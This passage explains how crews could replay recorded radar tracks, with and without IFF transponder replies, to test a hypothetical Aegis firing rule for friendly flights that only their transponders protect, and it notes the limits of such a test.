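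Crews could also test a new rule on the previous day's recorded tracks before activating it. They could run the recording once as it happened and once with all the IFF replies removed. Any friendly flight that met the firing conditions only in the second run was protected only by its transponder. With the invented Aegis rule, this test would show that fighters returning to the carrier relied on their transponders before one of those transponders failed. It would not reveal a fault absent from the recording, such as interference that began after the battery moved.
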